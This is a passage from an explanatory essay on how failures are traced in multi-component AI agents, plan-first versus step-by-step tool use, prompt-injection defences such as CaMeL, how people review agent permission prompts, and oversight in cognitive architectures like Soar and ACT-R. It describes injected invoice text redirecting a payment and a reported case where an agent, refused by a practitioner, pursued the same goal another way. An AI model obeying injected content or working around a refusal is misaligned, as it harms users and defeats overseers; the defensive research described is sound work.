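Zhao and colleagues point out that a poor score can mean that the log lacks the evidence or that the reader missed it. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that readers miss it. Qwen 7B, a small open model, named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short runs with any prompt they tried, while a simple probe of its activations found the step in 47.6%. Some of that gap may arise because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model wasn't. Zheng and colleagues could only probe small open models, so it isn't clear whether Opus 5 also detects more than it reports.

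*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses more realistic records. It contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces with 1,987 spans, in which annotators marked 841 errors. Some traces come from GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, and others from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. A model has to give both the location and the category of each error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the coding traces. The coding traces average more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for several models to process.

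Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, which sells AI evaluation software, retested TRAIL in 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% on GAIA and 1.4% on coding when it read each trace whole. When their software had it judge spans separately and added some checks on the whole run, the scores rose to 61.6% on GAIA and 63.8% on coding. The logs evidently held more than the model could extract in a single reading. But these scores are the share of reported errors that match an annotation, so errors that the software fails to report don't lower them.

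Judging spans separately also misses some problems. In one GAIA trace, an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. The span checks caught the invention and a badly formatted call, but only the checks on the whole run detected the poor retrieval and the wasteful repetition.

Larger benchmarks have a different weakness. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), each was made by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This makes the labels reliable, but planting an error can leave unintended clues to where it is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. It found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in the two agent systems that record their reasoning. In one of these systems,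 the recorded reasoning stopped right after the error. Models fine-tuned on those runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

People find long traces difficult too. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120.

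### A stale rule and a wrong payment

*TRACE* (2026) includes a planted fault that makes a good worked example. An agent's instruction file has an outdated rule that sends invoices under $50,000 through the standard payment route, although current policy sets the limit at $25,000. When a user asks the agent to pay an invoice for $45,000, it skips the procurement department. Here is the same fault in a hypothetical chain of four components:

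1. A retriever looks up the payment rule and returns the outdated version.
2. A language model compares the invoice with the rule and chooses the standard route.
3. A second model prepares a payment order for that route. The invoice record has a field marking it for procurement review, but this model acts only on the route.
4. A payment program sends the money while procurement's approval is still pending.

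The first visible sign of trouble is an unapproved payment, three stages after the retrieval error.

| Check | Where it runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response times and error rates | Each component | Passes |
| Correct use of the rule it received | Routing model | Passes, since 45,000 is less than 50,000 |
| Correct message types | Each interface | Passes, since the limit is a dollar amount and the route is a permitted one |
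| Rule matches current policy | Between retriever and routing model | Fails before any money moves |
| Route matches the invoice record | Between routing model and order preparation | Fails before any money moves |
| Payment has the required approval | End to end | Fails, without locating the error |

The two useful interface checks compare a message with something outside it, so someone has to anticipate the problem and maintain the reference for comparison. If the company keeps a current copy of the policy for the check, the retriever might as well use that copy. A more practical check might compare the version number of the retrieved rule with a register of current policies. The end-to-end check is a good backstop because nobody has to predict how the system might fail. If it runs just before the money is sent, it can also stop the payment.

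### Replay, swaps and blame

Because the four components are separate, an investigator can restart the chain from any saved message. She can change the limit in the retrieved rule to $25,000 and rerun the last three components. If the invoice now goes to procurement, the rule was a decisive error. She can also keep the outdated rule and swap in a different routing model. If that model also chooses the standard route, replacing the original wouldn't have helped.

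*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this kind of controlled comparison differential testing, and recommends ruling out the test and the surrounding software before blaming an agent. A wrong file permission, for instance, can make a correct action look like a mistake. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses similar methods on a large scale, correcting steps in failed runs and planting faults in successful ones to produce more than 2,000 runs with a known decisive error.

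Replay is less conclusive when a component is a language model, because the same prompt can produce different answers. One successful rerun might be luck, so the investigator needs several with the change and several without it. She also needs the system's memory and the outside data as they were at the time, and a website may have changed since. In a loop, changing one message can change the later messages between components. The retriever might receive a query that isn't in the original trace, and the investigator then has to run it live. In the chain, everything before the changed message stays valid and each later component runs only once.

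Even a clean replay may not show what was at fault. In the payment example, correcting the route at the second stage would also have prevented the wrong payment. Who&When's rule picks the earlier error, which puts the blame on the retriever. But the retriever found the right file, and the mistake was that nobody had updated the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point, that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame.

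The ICML case is harder still because no single component was broken. The new index and the retriever's scoring didn't match, though each could have worked with a compatible counterpart. Engineers could have fixed the mismatch by restoring the old index, or perhaps by adapting the scoring to the new one. When the evidence fits several causes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the verdict as unresolved.

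## Should a tool-using agent plan first or decide step by step?

Engineers fixed the order of the four components in the payment chain in advance, but a tool-using agent works out its own steps. A language model receives a request and a set of tools, such as an inbox search and a payment service, and chooses which to call. It can choose all the calls before running any of them, or choose each one after seeing the result of the last. Planning first is only partly safer. A person can read the whole plan before anything happens, and the plan can stop outside data from adding new actions, but it often leaves blank the details that matter most.

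### One invoice, two traces

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model alternate between a thought, a tool call and an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a canonical control loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Harlow Paper's October invoice if it matches the order. A ReAct trace might look like this:

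| Round | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the invoice | Search the inbox for "Harlow October" | One email with a PDF |
| 2 | Read the amount | Open the PDF | $4,800, with a note that Harlow's bank account has changed |
| 3 | Compare it with the order | Look up Harlow's order | $4,800 |
| 4 | The amounts match, so pay the new account | Pay $4,800 to the new account | Payment sent |

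An overseer can read each row as it appears and refuse any of the four calls before it runs. Yao and colleagues also show that a person can edit a thought during the run. Here, someone could replace the last thought with "confirm the new account with Harlow", and the agent would continue from there. (Whether a thought reflects the model's actual reasons is a separate problem.) But the overseer never has a description of the whole task to approve. When the overseer allowed the inbox search, nobody knew that a new bank account would come up.

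In Yao and colleagues' notation, the agent picks its action at step t from a context

*c*(t) = (*o*(1), *a*(1), …, *a*(t−1), *o*(t))

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an earlier action or thought. Every observation is therefore an input to every later choice, and the note in the PDF can influence everything after round 2.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, removed the observations from this context. A planner writes every step before any tool runs, with placeholders such as #E1 for results that don't exist yet. Workers then run the tools and fill in the placeholders, and a solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. For the invoice, the planner might write:

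| Step | Plan | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find Harlow's October invoice | Inbox search | #E1 |
| 2 | Extract the amount and account number from #E1 | Language model | #E2 |
| 3 | Look up Harlow's order | Order database | #E3 |
| 4 | Pay the amount in #E2 to the account in #E2 | Payment service | #E4 |

The overseer can approve, edit or refuse the whole plan before the agent opens any email. Monitoring software can compare each call with the plan and stop the run if they differ. A careful reader would also notice that no step uses #E3, which is a mistake. ReWOO's plan is a list without branches, so the payment would go ahead even if the order was for half the amount.

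However, the plan doesn't show which account will be paid. Step 4 refers to the account in #E2, which is unknown until step 2 has run, so someone who approves the plan approves a payment to whatever account a language model extracts from the PDF. To approve the actual payment, the overseer needs another checkpoint just before step 4. The ReAct trace already had this checkpoint.

Observations can derail a step-by-step agent even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Yao and colleagues attributed 23% of the failures they examined to searches that returned nothing useful. When Xu and colleagues, using GPT-3.5, made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on a set of multi-step questions fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. The ReAct agent often switched back and forth between failing tools until it ran out of space. With working tools, ReWOO was 4.4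 percentage points more accurate on average over six benchmarks, and it used 64% fewer tokens because a ReAct agent rereads its whole history at every step. ReWOO's characteristic failure was to plan around information that wasn't there, as when it planned to extract a person's age from an encyclopedia article that might not give it.

### CaMeL fixes the program and labels the data

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in an email, web page or file as an instruction, although the user never gave it. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, defends against this with a strict form of planning first. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it uses two language models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined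 model reads the untrusted data but has no tools, so it can only return a value. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
invoice = find_invoice("Harlow Paper", "October")
order = find_order("Harlow Paper")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Extract amount and account", invoice)
if bill.amount == order.amount:
    pay(bill.amount, bill.account)
```

The PDF cannot add a line to this program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The PDF can still affect the values, and therefore whether the last line runs.

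Willison had proposed a two-model design in 2023, but it had no check on the values, so a misleading document could still supply the wrong account. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels each value with information such as its source and who may read it. If the program computes *z* from the values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, then *z* inherits all their labels:

label(*z*) ⊇ label(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ label(*x*ₖ)

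The account number in `bill` is therefore labelled as coming from an email attachment, an untrusted source. If a rule for `pay` required the account to come from the company's supplier register, the interpreter would block the payment or ask the user about it.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak. When a program skips a branch, the interpreter doesn't relabel the variables that the branch would have changed, yet the fact that they haven't changed can reveal a secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also trusts the user's first prompt, so if a user pastes a suspicious email into the request, the email goes directly to the planner.

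### What the protection costs

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as a bank account, with and without injected instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with comparable performance on the tasks. Later runs showed a much larger drop in task performance. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with its label checks on and off, and *SPA* (2026) reports a similar comparison for another plan-first system. The table shows the share of tasks each system solved without an attack.

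| System and model | Tasks | Label checks off | Label checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| SPA | Average over task suites | 53.0% | 29.0% |

The banking figures come from 16 tasks with three runs each, so their margins of error exceed 20 points. CaMeL still plans first when the checks are off, so the drop measures only the effect of the labels. In SPA, the checks rejected about half of the plans, typically because a plan fed a tool's untrusted output into a more sensitive tool, as happens when the task is to read an invoice and then pay it.

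Garby and colleagues also separated the effects of planning from those of the labels. They looked at 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, if the user only wants a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment call for an attacker to exploit. In the other 47, which are more difficult, the plan already contains a call that could serve the attack, such as a payment call when the user asks to pay an invoice.

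Across the two models, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the label checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. That is a small measured gain for such a large loss of useful work, but the benchmark is probably a weak test of the checks, which should also stop attacks nobody has tried yet.

The loss can be avoided. Garby and colleagues built an agent that solved 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 with its checks on. During planning, before it sees any outside data, the agent can declare that the program may use a particular untrusted value in a sensitive call, and a reviewer can find these declarations in the program. Two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both on a task where the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, a request that labels can do little to make safe.

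A system can also be fairly secure without planning first. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an agent that decides step by step. It solved 59 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 29 for an adapted version of CaMeL. The adapted CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in that comparison, and the SecureClaw agent stopped nearly all.

### Plans that leave the decision open

A program can be fixed before it runs and still leave most of its actions undecided. In one of the banking tasks, the user wants the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner sometimes responded with a loop that went through the file and called whichever tool each instruction needed. The program didn't change during the run, but its actions depended on what the file contained. With the label checks off, two attacks succeeded this way. A person reviewing that plan could have read the program easily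 but would have learned almost nothing about what it would do.

Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Xu and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, in which the agent has to put a vase in a safe. The vase's location is unknown at the start, so a plan would have to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet. ReAct suits this game because the agent can look in one place and then decide where to look next. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the games.

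Many systems compromise by planning first and revising the plan along the way. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes one called Drift, in which a planner lists the expected tool calls and the limits on their inputs, and a validator decides whether to permit departures from the list. This gives an overseer a record of where the agent departed from its plan, which a ReAct trace doesn't provide. But a departure usually responds to something the agent has just read, so the data regain some influence over the agent's next steps. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) raises this objection to agents that write a high-level plan and then carry it out with a ReAct loop. It also notes that fixed-program designs have so far worked only in simple settings with a few well-defined tools, unlike web browsing.

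Revision also causes a problem for human approval, because someone who approved the original plan hasn't approved the revised one. Unless each revision goes back to that person, the approved plan soon stops matching what the agent is doing.

Developers are training models to call tools in the middle of their reasoning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that Qwen3 reasoning models with access to a Python tool made almost no tool calls in 400 attempts. After training that interleaved reasoning with code, the 30-billion-parameter version scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that alternates between reasoning and tool calls and keeps all its earlier reasoning in the message history. Its developers found that keeping the reasoning improved results, especially in long research and software tasks. An overseer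 of such a model gets a checkpoint at every tool call and plenty of text to read, but the plan may change at any of those calls.

A single step can also contain another model. Step 2 of the ReWOO plan calls a language model, one of the standard tools that Xu and colleagues provide. The plan determines when that model runs and what it receives, but not how it interprets the PDF. The same issue arises with the small models in Bhat and colleagues' system.

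A subagent, which is a second agent that the first one starts, can hide a whole loop behind one call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this is awkward for a monitor because, inside the subagent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still possible to tell that an agent chose it. It also checks the subagent's full history of actions when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has redirected it.

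### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But when Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a coding session, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

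Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with this classifier, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

Part of the problem is that prompts give people too little information to judge what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a single raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

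*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better permission prompts help people judge an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file would see the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

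| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, and reviewers using either one approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Still, the last display is an interesting way to address the main weakness of a step-by-step agent, which is that there is no plan to approve. The software uses the log to summarize what the agent will have done if the request is approved, and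 the reviewer judges that summary.

People seem to treat plans differently from individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. These rates don't measure how well plan review catches danger, because a developer may reject a plan for putting a function in the wrong file, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans people catch. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using an assistant for tasks such as flight bookings and credit card payments, found that plans that only seemed plausible could easily lead users to misplace their trust.

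A clearer display can make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a small preliminary study that people often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

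Users can also decide in advance by setting general rules instead of approving a plan. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and blocked about 40%. They had picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yan assigned some of the later participants only to the rules group, so the groups weren't fully randomised.

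Refusing a call may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. Refusing a plan at least rejects a whole approach. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a blocked agent receives an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and consults the user.

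If people read approval prompts less carefully as the prompts accumulate, it makes sense to save them for the calls that need them. The agents in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) ask for approval only when a call fails a label check, and one of them reduces failures further by considering the labels when it plans. In the invoice task, the search, the PDF and the order lookup could go ahead without a prompt. The user would be asked only whether to pay $4,800 to an account number that came from an email, and the number would be available to check by then.

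## How do cognitive architectures keep a tight loop open to inspection?

A tool-using agent that decides step by step keeps its goals, observations and unfinished reasoning in one long text. Cognitive architectures run a similar loop but keep this information in a shared symbolic memory, which engineers can record on every turn. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the fixed, task-independent machinery with which an agent learns, stores and applies knowledge. Soar and ACT-R are the oldest and most widely used. Researchers mainly use Soar to build AI agents and ACT-R to simulate human thought.

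### One turn of Soar's loop

Soar stores its knowledge of how to act as if-then rules. Its working memory describes the current situation as a set of items, each with an object, an attribute and a value, such as "3-litre jug, contents, 0". When working memory matches a rule's conditions, the rule fires and adds or removes items that other rules can match. The rules exchange information with perception, long-term memory and motor control through reserved areas of working memory called buffers.

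*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the cycle with a puzzle in which Soar must use a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug to get exactly 1 litre in one of them. An operator is an action Soar can choose, such as filling a jug. The table shows the first turn of one solution.

| Phase | What Soar does | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Adds new data from perception and long-term memory | Both jugs are empty and the goal is 1 litre |
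| Elaboration | Fires rules in parallel to draw conclusions, propose operators and rate them | Proposes filling either jug and rates the 3-litre jug as better |
| Selection | Compares the ratings, called preferences, by a fixed procedure | Selects "fill the 3-litre jug" |
| Application | Fires the rules that carry out the chosen operator | The 3-litre jug now contains 3 litres |
| Output | Sends any commands to other modules | Turns on a tap, if the jugs are real |

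Soar solves the puzzle in three more moves. It pours the 3 litres into the large jug, refills the small jug, and uses it to top up the large one, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

Elaboration continues until no more rules fire, and its conclusions last only as long as the facts they depend on. In Laird's example, a robot's rule proposes moving forward when the path is clear, and Soar withdraws the proposal as soon as an obstacle comes within range. This keeps many outdated conclusions out of the record.

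The loop is thoroughly interleaved, since perception, memory and rules all contribute on every turn, but they do so through working memory. An engineer who logs working memory and the preferences can therefore see which operators Soar considered and how its rules rated them. A ReAct trace shows only the action the agent took, unless the model's output happens to include alternatives. Explicit rules also suit mathematical checks. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2026 method for translating Soar models into PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state.

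The loop's speed limits what people can do with the log. In models of human behaviour, each decision represents about 50 milliseconds of thought. A minute of thought therefore produces about 1,200 decisions, so software would have to do most of the reading.

### When the rules can't decide

Suppose Soar has no rule that rates one jug above the other. Laird notes that many AI systems either choose at random in such cases or can't proceed. Soar instead declares an impasse, as it does whenever it has no operator to propose, can't choose between several, or can't immediately complete the one it has chosen. It then opens a substate, a separate workspace that records the type of impasse. There it can simulate filling each jug and create a preference that breaks the tie.

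An overseer can see from an impasse exactly where the agent's knowledge ran out. Substates also have access to perception and motor control only through the top state, the original workspace, so a monitor there can see every outgoing command even if the reasoning behind it took place several substates down.

The reasoning behind a decision is easier to lose. Soar automatically stores a snapshot after each decision, and Laird lists debugging among the uses of these snapshots. However, they cover only the top state, and Soar deletes a substate's contents once it resolves the impasse. The snapshots would therefore show which jug Soar filled but not what it had simulated first, so the log has to record substates separately.

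### A retrieval in ACT-R

ACT-R has a narrower shared memory. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes modules that place chunks, which are small records with labelled slots, in buffers where rules can detect them. Each cycle fires one rule, which changes the buffers or sends a request to a module, and the next cycle starts from the result. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that ACT-R's rules can test only the buffers, so a full record of the buffers contains every fact a rule could have acted on. The engineer also has to log which rule fired, because an ACT-R rule sends its commands straight to the modules, while Soar puts them in a buffer first.

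With so little room in the buffers, ACT-R models often have to store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later. If several chunks match a request, the one with the highest activation normally wins. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the activation of chunk *i* as

*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ  with  *B*ᵢ = ln(Σₖ 1/√*t*ₖ)

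The base level *B*ᵢ depends on the number of seconds, *t*ₖ, since each time the model used the chunk, so frequent and recent use both raise it. The second term comes from the current goal. The weights *W*ⱼ usually add up to 1 and are split equally among the items in the goal, and *S*ⱼᵢ is usually 2 minus the natural logarithm of the number of facts linked to item *j*.

Suppose a maintenance robot needs a spare bearing, which someone has just moved from store A to store B. The robot's memory contains both locations: it used "store A" 16, 25, 100 and 400 seconds ago, and it learned "store B" 4 seconds ago. The goal contains one item, "spare bearing", which is linked to both facts. The retrieval time is *F*e^(−*A*), and one of Brasoveanu's examples sets *F* to 50 milliseconds.

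| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 1/√*t* | 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Base level | −0.511 | −0.693 |
| Contribution from the goal | 1.307 | 1.307 |
| Activation | 0.796 | 0.614 |
| Retrieval time | 22.6 ms | 27.1 ms |

The robot retrieves the outdated location, store A. Three seconds earlier, the sums would have been 0.64 for store A and 1.00 for store B, and the robot would have gone to the right place. ACT-R also adds random noise to retrievals, and store A's lead of 0.18 is small enough that the robot would retrieve store B fairly often.

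In all these cases the buffers hold the same request, and the log shows only which answer came back. The history of use affects the decision without passing through the buffers. An engineer with precise timestamps can recover some of it by solving the time formula for activation, which here gives ln(50/22.6), or about 0.79. That works only for the chunk that was retrieved, so the log still wouldn't show how close the other one came to being retrieved.

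### Activations and utilities

Laird describes a "wall" between the facts that rules can test and the numbers the architecture keeps about those facts, such as activations. Rules can't read an activation or change it directly. Engineers can still read activations, because they are ordinary numbers in a program, and anyone with the access times can recalculate them. Laird suggests that the architecture could include a retrieved fact's activation in the buffer as a sign of confidence, but is more wary of letting rules alter it.

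Learned utilities are harder to interpret. ACT-R uses them to choose between rules that match the buffers, and whenever a reward arrives, it updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward. If two matching rules have utilities of 7 and 5, ACT-R will probably choose the first, but the numbers don't show which past rewards produced the difference.

In Soar, learned numeric values affect a choice only when the other preferences can't settle it. If a programmer writes a rule that rejects any movement leading to a collision, a high learned value for that movement can't override the rule. This restriction seems a better safeguard than logging the values, because it works even if nobody understands how they came about.

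### Learned rules that skip steps

Both architectures also learn rules that replace reasoning they used to do step by step. In Soar this is called chunking, though it produces rules and is unrelated to ACT-R's chunks. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and identifies the facts they used from outside the substate. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule. After the tie between the jugs, the new rule might be "if the goal is 1 litre and both jugs are empty, prefer filling the 3-litre jug".

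The next time the situation arises, Soar applies the new rule without reaching an impasse, so there is no look-ahead to inspect. The rule itself can still be read, and Laird writes that the current form of chunking ensures that learned rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. If that reasoning was mistaken, the rule is too. Soar doesn't use chunking for decisions based on numeric preferences, because the same situation might not produce the same choice again.

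ACT-R merges pairs of rules that fire one after the other. In the bearing example, one rule requests the location, and the next reads "store A" and sends the robot there. The merged rule is "if you need a spare bearing, go to store A". An engineer could then correct the stored location and see no change in the robot's behavior, because the merged rule doesn't retrieve it.

ACT-R gives a merged rule a low initial utility, so the rule takes over only after many repetitions, which leaves some time to notice it. Soar can apply a learned rule the next time the situation arises. Neither method removes the agent's interactions with its environment, so the log would still show the robot going to the wrong store.

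### Networks inside the loop

In Soar and ACT-R, the hidden numbers are attached to rules and facts that people can read. CLARION, another cognitive architecture, makes part of the decision in a neural network. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes CLARION as having an explicit level of rules and an implicit level of learned action tendencies, which jointly propose behaviour.

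Suppose a robot at a junction gives both levels equal weight. The rules score left at 0.6 and right at 0.4, while the network scores them at 0.2 and 0.7. The averages are 0.40 and 0.55, so the robot turns right. A log of the scores shows that the network's scores outweighed those of the rules, but not why the network scored the right turn higher.

CLARION can extract rules from its learned skills and train skills from rules. People can read an extracted rule, but the network remains in use and may behave differently in cases the rule doesn't cover. Training skills from rules moves knowledge that was once readable into the network's weights.

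SCREEN, the spoken-language system in the 1999 survey, relies far more on neural networks than on rules, but its control is symbolic. McGarry and colleagues describe six parts that build sentences from possible words, judge how plausible they are, analyse their grammar and meaning, correct errors, identify the speaker's purpose and store the analysis. Some modules run in sequence, and others run in parallel and need feedback from one another.

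The shared message format doesn't record why the correction part changes a speaker's words. The correction part removes pauses and repeated words with symbolic rules, so if a speaker says "on on Monday", an engineer can look up the rule that deleted the repeated word. It uses neural networks for the harder job of repairing phrases such as "on Monday, I mean Tuesday". An engineer can use the messages to find where "Monday" disappeared, but no rule explains why.

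The survey by McGarry and colleagues compares SCREEN's communication to that of CONNCERT, Wilson and Hendler's chemical-analysis system, in which symbolic supervisors oversee neural networks. This design is close to the modern idea of a monitor built into the loop. The survey mentions CONNCERT in only one sentence and gives no results, so it is evidence that the design existed, but not that the supervisors caught mistakes.

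### Language agents as cognitive architectures

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, apply this older vocabulary to agents built on language models. Their framework, CoALA, starts by comparing a rule to a model's response to a prompt. A rule rewrites one string as another, and a language model similarly turns a prompt *X* into *X* followed by a continuation *Y*, drawn from the probability distribution *P*(*Y* | *X*). The main drawback they name is that a language model lacks readable rules.

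In CoALA, working memory is a set of variables that persists between calls to the model. Ordinary code builds each prompt from some of these variables, then parses the reply and stores the results. Long-term memory has separate stores for experiences, facts and procedures. On each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

Each prompt uses only part of working memory, so a log should include the exact prompt as well as the variables. The framework also makes it easy to see which stages an agent lacks. Sumers and colleagues classify ReAct as an agent that only proposes, whereas Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, also evaluates and selects. An overseer of Tree of Thoughts can therefore read the rejected options, much as in Soar.

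Retrieval is less transparent in Generative Agents, a simulation of characters with long-term memories, than in ACT-R. The simulation ranks each memory by recency, importance as rated by a language model, and the similarity of its embedding to that of the current situation. Anyone can recalculate the recency score, but the other two depend on neural networks.

Sumers and colleagues also warn that letting an agent rewrite its procedures is much riskier than letting it rewrite its records of facts or experiences, because changes to procedures can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. In 2023, they knew of no language agent that rewrote its own methods of learning or decision-making.

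Fan and Lan looked for the older mechanisms in eight platforms for running language agents and 42 more specialised systems. Many could diagnose failures and recover from them. None combined named types of impasse, an isolated workspace for resolving them and a way to turn the solution into a rule, as Soar does. That judgement rests on their own coding of the systems, which nobody had independently repeated.

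### Language models inside Soar

Some researchers get these mechanisms by keeping Soar and adding a language model to it. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommendation system in which Soar makes the decisions and queries the model DeepSeek-V3 when it reaches an impasse. In one example, a rule based on genre favours the film *Dune*, another based on ratings favours *The Godfather*, and Soar can't choose. Software then writes a prompt with the user's preferences, the candidates and the reason for the impasse.

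The model replies with a recommendation and numbered reasons. In another example, it recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is a "quintessential" example of the genre. A converter turns the reply into conditions and an action, from which Soar learns a general rule to propose a candidate if it belongs to a genre the user prefers.

An overseer can read the prompt, the reply and the rule, and can delete the rule if it is bad. Comparing the reply with the rule shows that the rule leaves out the word "quintessential", so it would propose a mediocre cyberpunk film just as readily.

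But the rule has a weaker basis than one Soar learns from its own reasoning, whose conditions Soar finds by working back through rules that actually ran. In CogRec, the conditions come from reasons the language model wrote, which may differ from whatever produced its answer. The rule is also permanent and lets Soar skip asking the model again in similar cases, so one bad reply could affect many later recommendations without another impasse to draw attention to it. It would make sense for someone to review each new rule before Soar uses it.

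NL2GenSym uses language models earlier, to write the rules. One model turns a description of a problem into Soar rules, Soar runs them, and a second model reads the execution traces and suggests improvements. Yuan and colleagues report a success rate above 86%, with solutions taking about twice the minimum number of decision cycles. They tested only water-jug problems, where solutions are easy to check. Once the rules are finished, Soar can run them without a language model, so the whole loop is as easy to read as in the original architecture.

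*NL2CA* (2025) also uses a language model to write rules, but starts from people's written accounts of their experience. A reviewer can compare the rules with those accounts, although the model's own knowledge also influences the rules.

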